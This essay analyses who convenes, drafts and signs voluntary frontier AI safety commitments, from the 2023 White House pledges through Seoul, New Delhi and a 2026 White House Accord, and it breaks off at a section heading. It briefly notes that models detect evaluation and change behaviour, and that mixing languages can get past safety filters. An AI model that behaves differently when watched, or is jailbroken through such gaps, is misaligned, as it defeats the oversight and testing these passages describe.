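# Who drafts, chairs and signs frontier AI commitments made outside intergovernmental bodies

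## The jobs involved in making a frontier AI commitment

A frontier AI commitment is a written promise about how a company that builds the most capable AI systems will behave. The company might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to let outsiders inspect its security. Since 2023, summit hosts, single governments, company executives and panels of independent experts have produced most of these promises, rather than the United Nations or any other standing organisation of states. Who drafts, chairs, signs and checks differs from case to case.

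Frontier AI commitments are a large part of the existing governance of the most capable systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to treaty-based inspection on the nuclear model. Rost treats the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments as the mechanism now operating for these systems, but rates them the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgment.

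### What developers promise

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Some laws define the frontier by the amount of computing used in training. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the University of Cambridge among many others, defines it by capability and sets no threshold for size or compute. Capability is the more useful guide here because the first question about any commitment is whether the companies with the strongest models have joined it.

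Commitments tend to make the same kinds of promises. Testing means measuring what a model can do and looking for ways to misuse it, including "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A threshold is a level of measured capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards, delay release or stop training. Security mostly means preventing theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, since anyone who has them can run the model. Reporting means telling a government or the public about test results and accidents. Audit means that someone outside the company checks whether it is keeping its other promises. Many developers publish a *safety framework*, a document that sets out which severe risks they test for, their thresholds, and what they will do when a model reaches one.

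Reporting and audit have the least public infrastructure to support them. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation, verification or accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document with four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent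 external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The accord therefore covers testing, some security and a good deal of auditing, but none of its layers sets a level of capability at which a company must hold a model back.

### Pledge, code, contract, treaty

The same promise can bind tightly or hardly at all, depending on the kind of document that contains it.

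A *voluntary pledge*, such as the Accord, has no legal force. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists self-policing as one of the Accord's three terms, alongside pressing ahead and projecting optimism. A company that breaks a pledge loses reputation and perhaps customers, which can seriously harm it. The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, point out that pressure from campaigners, customers and trade associations can make voluntary rules mandatory in practice.

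A *code backed by law* spells out a way to meet a duty that a statute sets in general terms. Signing is still optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the statute in some other way.

A *private contract* binds the parties who make it, and a court can enforce it. A contract can also make an earlier voluntary pledge binding. Abbott and Snidal give the example of the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, which governments, energy companies and human rights groups drafted in 2000 as non-binding guidance on guarding oil fields and mines. Investors and host governments later wrote the principles into binding agreements. Some AI arrangements have two sides, as a contract does, but it is not clear that they are contracts. For example, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed with the Trump administration to share early versions of their models so that the Commerce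 Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could evaluate them before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

A *treaty* binds only the states that ratify it. It affects companies indirectly, through the laws those states then pass. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, had adopted 188 labour conventions by June 2007, and Abbott and Snidal describe their ratification as highly uneven.

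Ordinary legislation is the backdrop to all four, and it doesn't need developers' consent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Such a statute would not be a commitment, but the prospect of legislation is one of the usual reasons companies make commitments.

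### The jobs

Suppose four developers plan to promise that outside auditors may inspect their safety work. Several people have to work on that promise before it is made, and more have to work on it afterwards.

The *convener* invites the parties, names the subject and sets the deadline. If the convener invites the four developers and no auditors, no participant has a professional interest in what auditors need to see. The *drafter* writes the text that the others comment on and controls its revisions. The *chair* runs the meetings, orders the agenda and declares when the parties have agreed, which requires judgment when a point is contested. The *secretariat* is the staff who prepare papers, collect comments and keep the record. When a long document draws hundreds of comments, whoever summarises them helps decide which ones count.

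The *decision rule* is how the parties adopt the text. Under consensus, any one of the four developers can block the clause on publishing audit results. Under majority vote, three can impose it on the fourth. If each party chooses whether to sign, nobody can remove the clause, but a company that dislikes it can decline to sign. A *signatory* has agreed that the finished text applies to it. A *holdout* is a company or state that matters to the subject and declines to join.

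The last job is that of the *monitor*, who checks and reports whether signatories do what they promised. In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) argue that a third party usually stands between the rule-maker and the company that must obey, although people wrongly picture regulation as involving only those two. This intermediary supplies expertise, helps with implementation or watches the company. The auditors in the example are intermediaries in this sense.

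Who drafts a commitment affects both its content and the negotiation that follows, even if the other jobs stay with the same people. If the developers' lawyers write the first draft, it might commit each company to engaging an independent auditor to review its safety controls at suitable intervals. If a consumer group writes it, it might require an auditor whom no signatory selects or pays to inspect each model before release and publish the findings. A press release could describe both in identical words as promises to admit outside auditors, but they differ on who picks the auditor, when the auditor arrives and who reads the result. Critics would have to argue for adding publication to the lawyers' draft, whereas developers would have to argue publicly for removing it from the consumer group's draft.

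In the Accord, the companies promise to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement lacks both a common auditor appointed by the government and a single method of testing. So on the choice of auditor, the clause is much closer to the lawyers' draft.

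One organisation often holds several jobs at once. A government may convene, chair and supply the secretariat, and a company may draft, sign and monitor itself. A *multi-stakeholder coalition* is a group in which at least two types of participant (states, companies, civil society or international organisations) share in making a text.

### Inside and outside

An *intergovernmental body* is a standing organisation whose member states adopt its texts, such as the UN or the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. A commitment is *outside* such bodies if none of them adopts it as its own. Some cases are harder to classify. A G7 text is outside, because the G7 is a group of governments with no founding treaty or permanent staff. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also outside, because independent experts wrote it and companies choose whether to sign, even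 though the EU is an organisation of states and an EU law gives the code its weight. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is inside, because states negotiated and adopted it within the organisation, regardless of who else took part.

States also negotiate outside intergovernmental bodies. A *core group*, a small set of states that steers a negotiation, can move a subject out of the forum where it has stalled and invite whoever is willing to take part.

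The usual complaint about intergovernmental forums is the veto. Many work by consensus, so the member most opposed to a rule decides how strict it can be. Autonomous weapons have been on the agenda of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for years, and *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites research on how hard states there have found it to agree. Treaties also take time to negotiate, sign, ratify and write into national law, and a developer can release several generations of model in the meantime.

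The third complaint is that companies have no seat, though they have the models and the test results and employ most of the people who understand them. The ILO is a rare exception, where governments send half the delegates to the main organs and employers and workers send a quarter each. Companies have resisted when UN bodies have tried to write rules for them. Business opposed the draft norms on corporate human rights duties that a UN sub-commission approved in 2003, and an earlier UN draft code of conduct for transnational corporations failed.

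Abbott's essay with Benjamin Faude, *Low-Cost Institutions*, describes informal international bodies that officials, companies and campaigners can join alongside states or in place of them. These bodies have lighter procedures than treaty organisations, but they can adopt only non-binding standards because they rest on non-binding understandings.

Defenders of the UN also reply that a universal organisation at least gives every government a seat. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles for AI and found no comprehensive, representative global framework among them. Natorski adds that only a few states take a continuous part in the most important international work on AI. People in the remaining countries will live with the same models, but had no elected representative in the discussions.

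How much that should count depends on what makes a rule legitimate. *Good Governance at the Supranational Scale* (Esty, 2006) accepts that rule-making above the state will always lack proper democratic foundations and looks for other sources of legitimacy, including expertise and fair procedure. On that view, a commitment made outside intergovernmental bodies can earn some legitimacy if its drafters publish drafts, take comments and give reasons. Many such processes do none of this, as the UN's defenders rightly say. Their reply is weaker in practice, because universal membership does not by itself bring in the few companies whose conduct is at issue.

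Natorski would say that the contrast is exaggerated. He argues that companies and campaigners now sit in many AI forums, but states still control the agenda, the negotiation and the implementation. His evidence comes mainly from bodies such as the UN, the OECD, the G7 and NATO, where one would expect states to be in charge, so it is less relevant to a pledge that companies draft for themselves.

An intergovernmental body can also help start an initiative and leave others to run it. Abbott and Snidal think intergovernmental bodies make good conveners, since companies and campaigners who distrust each other may both accept one as impartial. The UN Environment Programme co-founded the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets standards for companies' social and environmental reports, then took a supporting role while companies and NGOs ran it.

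### The governance triangle

When a commitment is made outside intergovernmental bodies, someone else has to do the jobs involved in making it. The best-known map of the candidates is the "governance triangle", which *The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) first set out for voluntary standards on labour, the environment and human rights. States are at the top corner, and firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) are at the two lower ones. Each scheme is a point, and the larger a group's share in running the scheme, the closer the point is to that group's corner. "NGO" here covers every private actor except the firms being regulated, including trade unions, student groups and socially responsible investors.

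Schemes fall into seven zones, depending on whether states, firms, NGOs or some combination of them are in control. In three zones, a single group has control. For example, firms run Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme after the Bhopal disaster, while the Sullivan Principles of 1977 are an NGO scheme. In three more zones, two groups share control. Firms and NGOs run the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, and states and firms share control of the UN Global Compact. Very few schemes are run by states and NGOs without firms, because firms strongly resist such arrangements. In the last zone, all three groups share control, as in the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds.

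Abbott and Snidal then name four competences a group needs to regulate well. One is *expertise*, which includes knowledge of the business and of the norms at stake. Another is *operational capacity*, meaning money, managers and the ability to put a rule into effect. The rule-maker also needs *independence* from the firms that the rule binds, and *representativeness*, so that the rule reflects more than one party's interests. They rate each kind of actor roughly as follows:

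| Actor | Expertise | Operational capacity | Independence | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Unmatched on their own business | Strong management | None | Narrow economic interests |
| NGOs | Strong on norms, weak on business | Can rouse public opinion; short of money and managers | Substantial | Varies, and critics often dispute it |
| States acting across borders | Limited knowledge of business practice | Reduced authority abroad | Doubtful where national interests are at stake | Their own citizens |
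| Intergovernmental bodies | Often better than a single state's | Little authority, money or management | Relatively high | Often better than a single state's |

No row in the table is good in every column. A firm knows its business because it runs it, but that also means it cannot be independent. An NGO is independent because it is outside the business, so it sees less of what happens there. Developed states come closest to having all the qualities, but only on domestic matters. When the subject crosses borders, a government knows less and its impartiality becomes suspect.

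The gap in expertise is probably wider for frontier AI than for timber or clothing. An inspector can count trees, but Rost notes that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to the weights and training logs is not enough to determine how a model will act once it is in use.

Abbott and Snidal favour combining actors as the remedy, but they acknowledge the drawbacks. Parties who distrust each other bargain slowly, and few schemes include all three groups; some of those were temporary and others weak. In *The governor's dilemma*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues argue that nobody can govern without relying on agents, and that the most competent agents are the hardest to control because the governor needs what they contribute. A government that asks developers to draft their own safety rules gets the best-informed drafters available, but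 also gives them leverage over the result.

Abbott and Snidal acknowledge that one limitation of the triangle is that it represents a scheme's whole life as a single point, even though the groups in it do different things at different stages. The regulatory functions they list are making rules, promoting them, implementing them, monitoring, judging compliance and imposing sanctions. Setting the agenda comes before all of these and can also be a separate job. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015), in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, give the example of the European Commission, whose right to propose laws shapes what the EU's member states decide.

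A president and six companies signed the Accord. The companies' own teams do the first round of checking, and their boards receive the reports. An NGO has a part only if a company hires it as its evaluator. Placing the Accord between the states' corner and the firms' would be accurate, but less informative than listing these jobs.

### What counts as having worked

Four tests of success are enough to compare one way of dividing the jobs with another. A commitment can pass some of them and fail others.

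1. *The developers that matter signed.* Which ones matter depends on the subject. The Accord has six signatories, all of them American, which may be enough for a promise about internal controls in the United States. It would not be enough for a promise whose value depends on everybody's restraint, since no Chinese developer is among them.

2. *The text asks for more than they already did.* Some scholars of forest certification, whom Abbott and Snidal cite, think that firms use voluntary codes largely to advertise existing practice. The test works best clause by clause. Developers already monitored their own models before September 2026, so the Accord's first layer may have changed little. Its promise of outside assessment has a better claim to be new, because the companies had been doing much of their own safety testing.

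3. *They kept it.* Abbott and Snidal explain why this is hard. With a technical standard, such as the shape of a plug, every new user gives the next company more reason to conform. A costly rule of conduct has no such pull, because a company does best when its rivals comply and it does not. Months of safety testing look like a costly rule of conduct. Outsiders also need to be able to read the promise before they can say whether anyone kept it. In September 2026 a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems that supports his executive order of June 2, and objected to a confidential process (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

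4. *It outlasted a change of host or government.* President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to share safety test results with the government and leaned heavily on voluntary commitments. Trump scrapped it on his first day back in the White House, as CGTN (2026) recalls. A commitment that depends on one convener's interest is exposed to the next election, or to the next summit host's choice of theme.

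The first two tests are in tension because the easiest way to get every developer's signature is to ask for nothing new. The pressure to ask for little grows when several schemes compete for members. Abbott and Snidal observe that rival forestry and clothing schemes had an incentive to attract companies by offering lower standards. A full list of signatories therefore shows little until someone has compared the text with what the signatories were already doing. A commitment could also pass all four tests without making any model safer if its drafters chose the wrong things to promise.

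## Convening: who invites the parties and sets the subject

The convener has usually settled what a commitment will be about before anyone drafts it. For example, a minister who invites chief executives to discuss biological weapons will probably get promises about dangerous capabilities rather than jobs.

The guest list determines who can object to a clause while it is still easy to change, because companies that join later can only accept or reject what the earlier guests agreed. A deadline matters because, without one, a developer can study an awkward clause indefinitely. Publicity rewards the companies that sign and makes it embarrassing to be the only large developer that hasn't. Some conveners can also threaten to legislate if the talks fail. Only a government with power over the companies can make that threat credibly, so a host abroad usually needs something else to offer.

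A convener can do all of this without drafting any of the text. In the three best-known cases, it is hard to find out who drafted it.

### The White House, 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to a meeting. The White House says it then hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity threats and best practices, at the companies' request. On July 21 the administration announced voluntary commitments from those four companies plus Amazon, Meta and Inflection. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reports that some senior officials thought the industry had been reckless in its first releases and hoped that pledges would help the government get ahead of the technology.

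The companies made eight promises. They would test their systems for security before release, partly through independent experts, and share with each other, governments, civil society and academics what they learned about managing risks. They would protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, and make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. They would develop watermarks or similar tools so that users could recognise AI-generated content, and publish each system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They would also prioritise research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

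None of the eight commitments has a date or a number attached, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking one. For example, Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), a report by NPR, notes that the announcement did not explain who the outside testers would be or how they would be chosen. The only concrete example of outside testing was a public test of some companies' systems at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas that August.

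Little is public about how officials and companies settled the wording. According to the clearest account, DeepLearning.AI's article *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, Biden, Harris and other officials formulated the terms in consultation with technology leaders. The White House likewise describes the administration as developing the commitments, and says it consulted 20 other governments, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the UK, but not China. Neither source names a drafter or identifies a clause that the companies changed. Officials probably drafted the text, but the companies had to accept every line, and the DeepLearning.AI article suggests that they may already have been following most of the commitments.

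In its July 21 fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the administration also announced that it was preparing an executive order and that Biden would pursue bipartisan legislation. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the government would use every lever it had to enforce the commitments, but added that "we do need legislation". The threat of legislation was mild, since Congress might never act, but it gave companies a reason to sign early, because early signatories could hope to influence whatever came next.

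From the first day, critics objected to who was invited. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that technology companies belonged in the conversation but should not lead it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, argued that established firms can use such agreements to their own advantage while newcomers have no say. Harris met separately with consumer protection, labour and civil rights leaders that July, but only companies were parties to the text.

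Over the following year, what seven large companies had been willing to promise became a starting point for government policy towards the whole industry. This weakened one possible reply to Menaldo, that a start-up was free to ignore a voluntary pledge. In September 2023 eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability) accepted the eight promises that the first seven had settled. Biden's executive order followed in October. When Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, the White House said the order had built on the voluntary commitments.

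The complaint returned under the next president. In August 2026 the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models, which the White House declined to publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Incumbents had a stronger advantage than in 2023, when newcomers could read the commitments.

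### Seoul, 2024

The UK government began the series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It hosted the second summit with South Korea, and on May 21, 2024 the two governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

This group of invited companies was much broader than Washington's. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai from China. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20 signatories.

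Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the company should assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It should set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It should also describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds. If no safeguard can do this, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

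On paper, a developer that signed at Seoul has accepted that it might have to abandon a product, which goes further than anything in the White House list. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, so the easiest way to keep the commitment is to set the thresholds high. The text recommends input from trusted outsiders, including the company's home government "as appropriate". A company may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

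Shared thresholds would have closed that gap, and the hosts tried to secure them. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement agreeing to work on common thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons or that evades human oversight. They planned to have proposals ready to discuss before the French summit. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement, although a Chinese company had signed the developers' text the day before.

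The hosts had less power to threaten the companies than Biden did. They could legislate for their own markets, but most of the 16 companies have their headquarters elsewhere. The summits did, however, give companies a deadline. A developer that signed in May 2024 knew that governments and journalists would gather in Paris the following February and could ask to see its framework. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo from an Oxford-led group, argues that this regular schedule was essential in turning early discussions into firm commitments. The section on checking covers how many companies then published an adequate framework.

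No official source names the author of the Seoul text. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that the companies signed it, but not who wrote it. AGORA files the document as one proposed by a private company, but that catalogue label is weak evidence of authorship. The text's paragraph on current best practices covers the subjects of all eight White House promises in the same order, from testing models to addressing the world's greatest challenges, so whoever wrote the text almost certainly worked from the American list. The thresholds and the promise to hold back a model were additions to that list, and it is not known whether officials or companies suggested them.

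### New Delhi, 2026

France hosted the third AI summit in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth a year later. On February 19, 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. He called company executives onto the stage, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi joined them for a photograph.

In the Carnegie India essay collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count 13 signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven, none of them Chinese: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

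The companies made two promises. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. According to Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework*, companies may release the statistics directly or through international collaborations. The second is to improve testing of how well models work in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect. The Asia Group adds that the usage data is due by the next summit, and that companies are expected to report progress through channels such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

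Accounts of who wrote this text conflict, and it remains unclear who chose the final wording. *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Centre for Public Policy Research in Kochi, states that the Indian government drew up the commitments and the companies endorsed them, but gives no evidence. Vaishnaw, however, told the audience that the companies had "come together to make a set of voluntary commitments", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). A minister has reason to present a government draft as the industry's own idea. But only the companies knew what usage data they could release, so they may well have written that part. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language promise the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy for it.

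India's leverage was probably commercial. Nolan reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) that Anthropic had just opened an office in Bengaluru and revealed that India was its second-largest market, while OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a new Tata data centre business. It can't have been hard for either company to agree to two fairly undemanding promises and a photograph with the prime minister.

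### Whether a rotating host lets the subject drift

The summits have no permanent convener, and each host has largely chosen its own subject, so promises made under one host may no longer get attention under the next. Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in the declarations governments endorsed at each summit and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, six at Paris and none at New Delhi. But word counts are a crude measure, and companies did not write or sign those declarations. Comparing what developers promised at Seoul and at New Delhi is more informative.

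| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Use of AI in the economy; performance across languages and cultures |
| Testing | Risk assessment before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Better evaluation in neglected languages and contexts |
| Publication | A safety framework, with reasons for later changes | Anonymised, aggregated usage data |
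| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | None |
| Holding back a model | Required if risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | None |
| Deadline | Framework due by the next summit | Usage data due by the next summit |

The subject clearly changed, since the New Delhi commitments give no indication that anyone thought frontier models might be dangerous. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people at the summit had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

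The Seoul commitments still apply to the companies that signed them, even though India chose a different subject for its summit. But voluntary commitments have force mainly while someone keeps asking companies about them, and a summit on economic development is a poor occasion to ask a developer about its thresholds for biological weapons risk.

It is harder to show that rotation caused the change. The timing is consistent with this, since references to safety held steady while the UK was a host and fell when it stopped being one. But the politics of AI changed in the same period, so a permanent British or American host might have dropped safety too. At the Paris summit the US vice president criticised European regulation and called for more attention to AI's opportunities. Days later the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States remodelled its institute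 that June.

The best evidence that the host still made a difference comes from later in 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all signed in New Delhi, and seven months later they also signed the White House Accord on monitoring and outside auditing. Much else had changed by then, but the leading developers were evidently willing to make safety promises in 2026 when a convener with power over them asked.

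The language promise also relates to the old subject. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, cited the promise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief on testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks. The brief explains that a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language in which it has had less safety training. An attacker can also mix languages or scripts in a single request to get past a filter. The brief describes a joint test, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that used more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. Safeguards against "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its rules, were consistently the weakest, especially outside English.

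A developer could keep the New Delhi promise by looking for dangerous gaps in its safeguards or by checking whether its chatbot gives good farming advice in Telugu. The New Delhi text lets companies decide whether to consider severe risks, which the Seoul text requires them to do.

### What a wider agenda gains

Defenders of the newer summits reply that the early ones dealt with the worries of a few rich countries. India organised its summit around people, planet and progress, and asked who would have access to computing power, whose languages AI would handle and who would benefit. Singh and colleagues regard these as legitimate principles for organising cooperation, rather than questions to postpone until safety is settled.

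The numbers partly support them. The UK invited Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda to Bletchley, where 28 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration. But according to Velasco and colleagues, only a smaller group attended the leaders' session on the second day and agreed a further statement on safety testing. Seoul used the same format. Ten countries, including South Korea as host, and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration there, and none of the ten was in Africa or Latin America. By Singh and colleagues' count, 92 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including China and Russia. The United States and the UK also endorsed it, after refusing to sign in Paris.

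A working group at New Delhi also produced something useful for some of the new members. The Trusted AI Commons is a shared collection of tests, benchmarks and auditing tools, meant especially for countries that can't afford to build their own. CPPR gives the example of Nigeria or Tanzania checking whether an AI system the government plans to buy treats people fairly. A promise by OpenAI about bioweapons thresholds would not help with that. According to CPPR, 22 countries and UNICEF have endorsed the Commons, but the United States has not.

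This is a good argument for a wider declaration, but it does much less to explain the companies' narrow promises. Ninety-two governments had to accept the declaration's wording, but the developers' commitments were in a separate document that only 13 companies had to accept. India could have kept its whole development agenda, attracted more countries, and still asked those companies for a third promise, such as reporting on how they had applied their Seoul frameworks. Perhaps it didn't ask because the US delegation was openly hostile to global oversight of AI, or perhaps safety wasn't a priority. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) observes that safety was not a core theme.

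### A proposal for two tracks

Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo before the Paris summit, when the agenda was already widening. They propose splitting the summit series into two tracks. One would deal only with the governance of advanced AI, under a core group of countries chosen for criteria such as AI capabilities, expert talent, regulation and authority over leading developers. The other would cover AI in the public interest and invite many more participants, and the host would set its agenda.

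The proposed core group has 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the United States. Leading AI companies would take part in this track, as observers if only states could be members. Core members would bid to host and would choose each host two years ahead, with the role rotating between regions. The past, present and next hosts would form a "troika" to plan the agenda together. A small permanent staff would work across summits, and meetings between summits would track progress on earlier promises.

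The memo has 30 authors, who do not all endorse every recommendation. They include Duncan Snidal, who co-authored the governance triangle, and two people from Google DeepMind, whose parent company would presumably be an observer.

With such a system in place in 2026, India could have run its development summit exactly as it wished, while developers answered questions about their thresholds at a separate meeting. That would deal with the drift directly. But the suggested core group has no African or Latin American member, so Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which all attended Bletchley, would lose their part in the talks about the most dangerous systems. Velasco and colleagues accept that a small group will seem less legitimate, but think it more likely to reach results. They add that countries with fewer resources already have a place in global institutions that deal with AI more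 broadly. A Kenyan minister might answer that a pandemic started with the help of an AI model would spread to countries outside the core group.

The tracks would also be hard to separate. Language testing seems to be a public interest subject, yet the Frontier Model Forum's brief includes it in testing for weapons risks. Velasco and colleagues anticipate the objection that their split is artificial, and reply that advanced AI poses problems distinctive enough to need its own track.

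Making companies observers would change less than it appears to. They could speak but not veto the core group's declarations. They could still refuse to sign any promise about their own conduct, and those promises have been the summits' most specific results. Observer status would matter more if the core group began to write common thresholds, because companies would then be commenting on a text that governments controlled.

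The proposal also leaves each host with final authority over what its summit produces, so a determined host could still change the summit's subject. It cannot create political will, which Velasco and colleagues consider more important than any particular design. The core group would need the United States, whose delegation in New Delhi rejected centralised oversight of AI.

The troika and the small permanent staff look like the most useful parts of the plan. They are also the easiest to adopt, because neither requires countries to agree on who belongs in an inner circle. Three hosts could decide to open every summit with a public account of what companies promised at earlier ones.

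Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, when the New Delhi usage data is due. Singh and colleagues suggest that the Swiss open talks on an international laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, that would audit AI models independently. Under the present arrangements, the Swiss government can take up that idea, ask developers about their Seoul thresholds, or choose a different subject.

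## Drafting by the companies themselves

Nobody has confirmed who wrote the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments or the New Delhi ones. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a known author. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, circulated the draft, and his company and five others signed the result. That makes it a good case for examining the usual argument for letting companies write their own commitments:

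1. Companies know their own systems better than anyone else does.
2. They are more likely to keep promises that they wrote themselves.
3. They can agree on a text in days, while a treaty takes years.
4. So companies should draft the commitments that apply to them.

### How the Accord was written

In August 2026 the Trump administration was considering a national body, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, to test advanced models for cyber and security risks before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the idea, as did some senior officials. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic account of reporting by Politico, describes a mid-August call in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told Trump he did not support it and urged him to choose regulators who shared his enthusiasm for innovation.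 David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, had suggested a looser voluntary association, like the film industry's Motion Picture Association.

The Accord began at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in late September, as Gold first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) for the news site Semafor. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles that the major AI companies could accept before their next meeting with Trump. He shared a draft with other executives, and Huang helped persuade them.

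Officials had some part in the wording. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays a second Politico report in which five people familiar with the meeting described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before September 29, when the executives agreed to it over lunch at the White House. It is unclear which words the officials changed.

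Civil society seems to have had no part in the drafting. The guests named in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls data centers 'superintelligence factories'* and Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella* all came from companies or the government. The accounts of the drafting mention no campaign group, trade union or academic, though someone may have consulted one privately. In 2023 the White House did at least meet civil society groups separately.

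### What companies know, and what they wrote down

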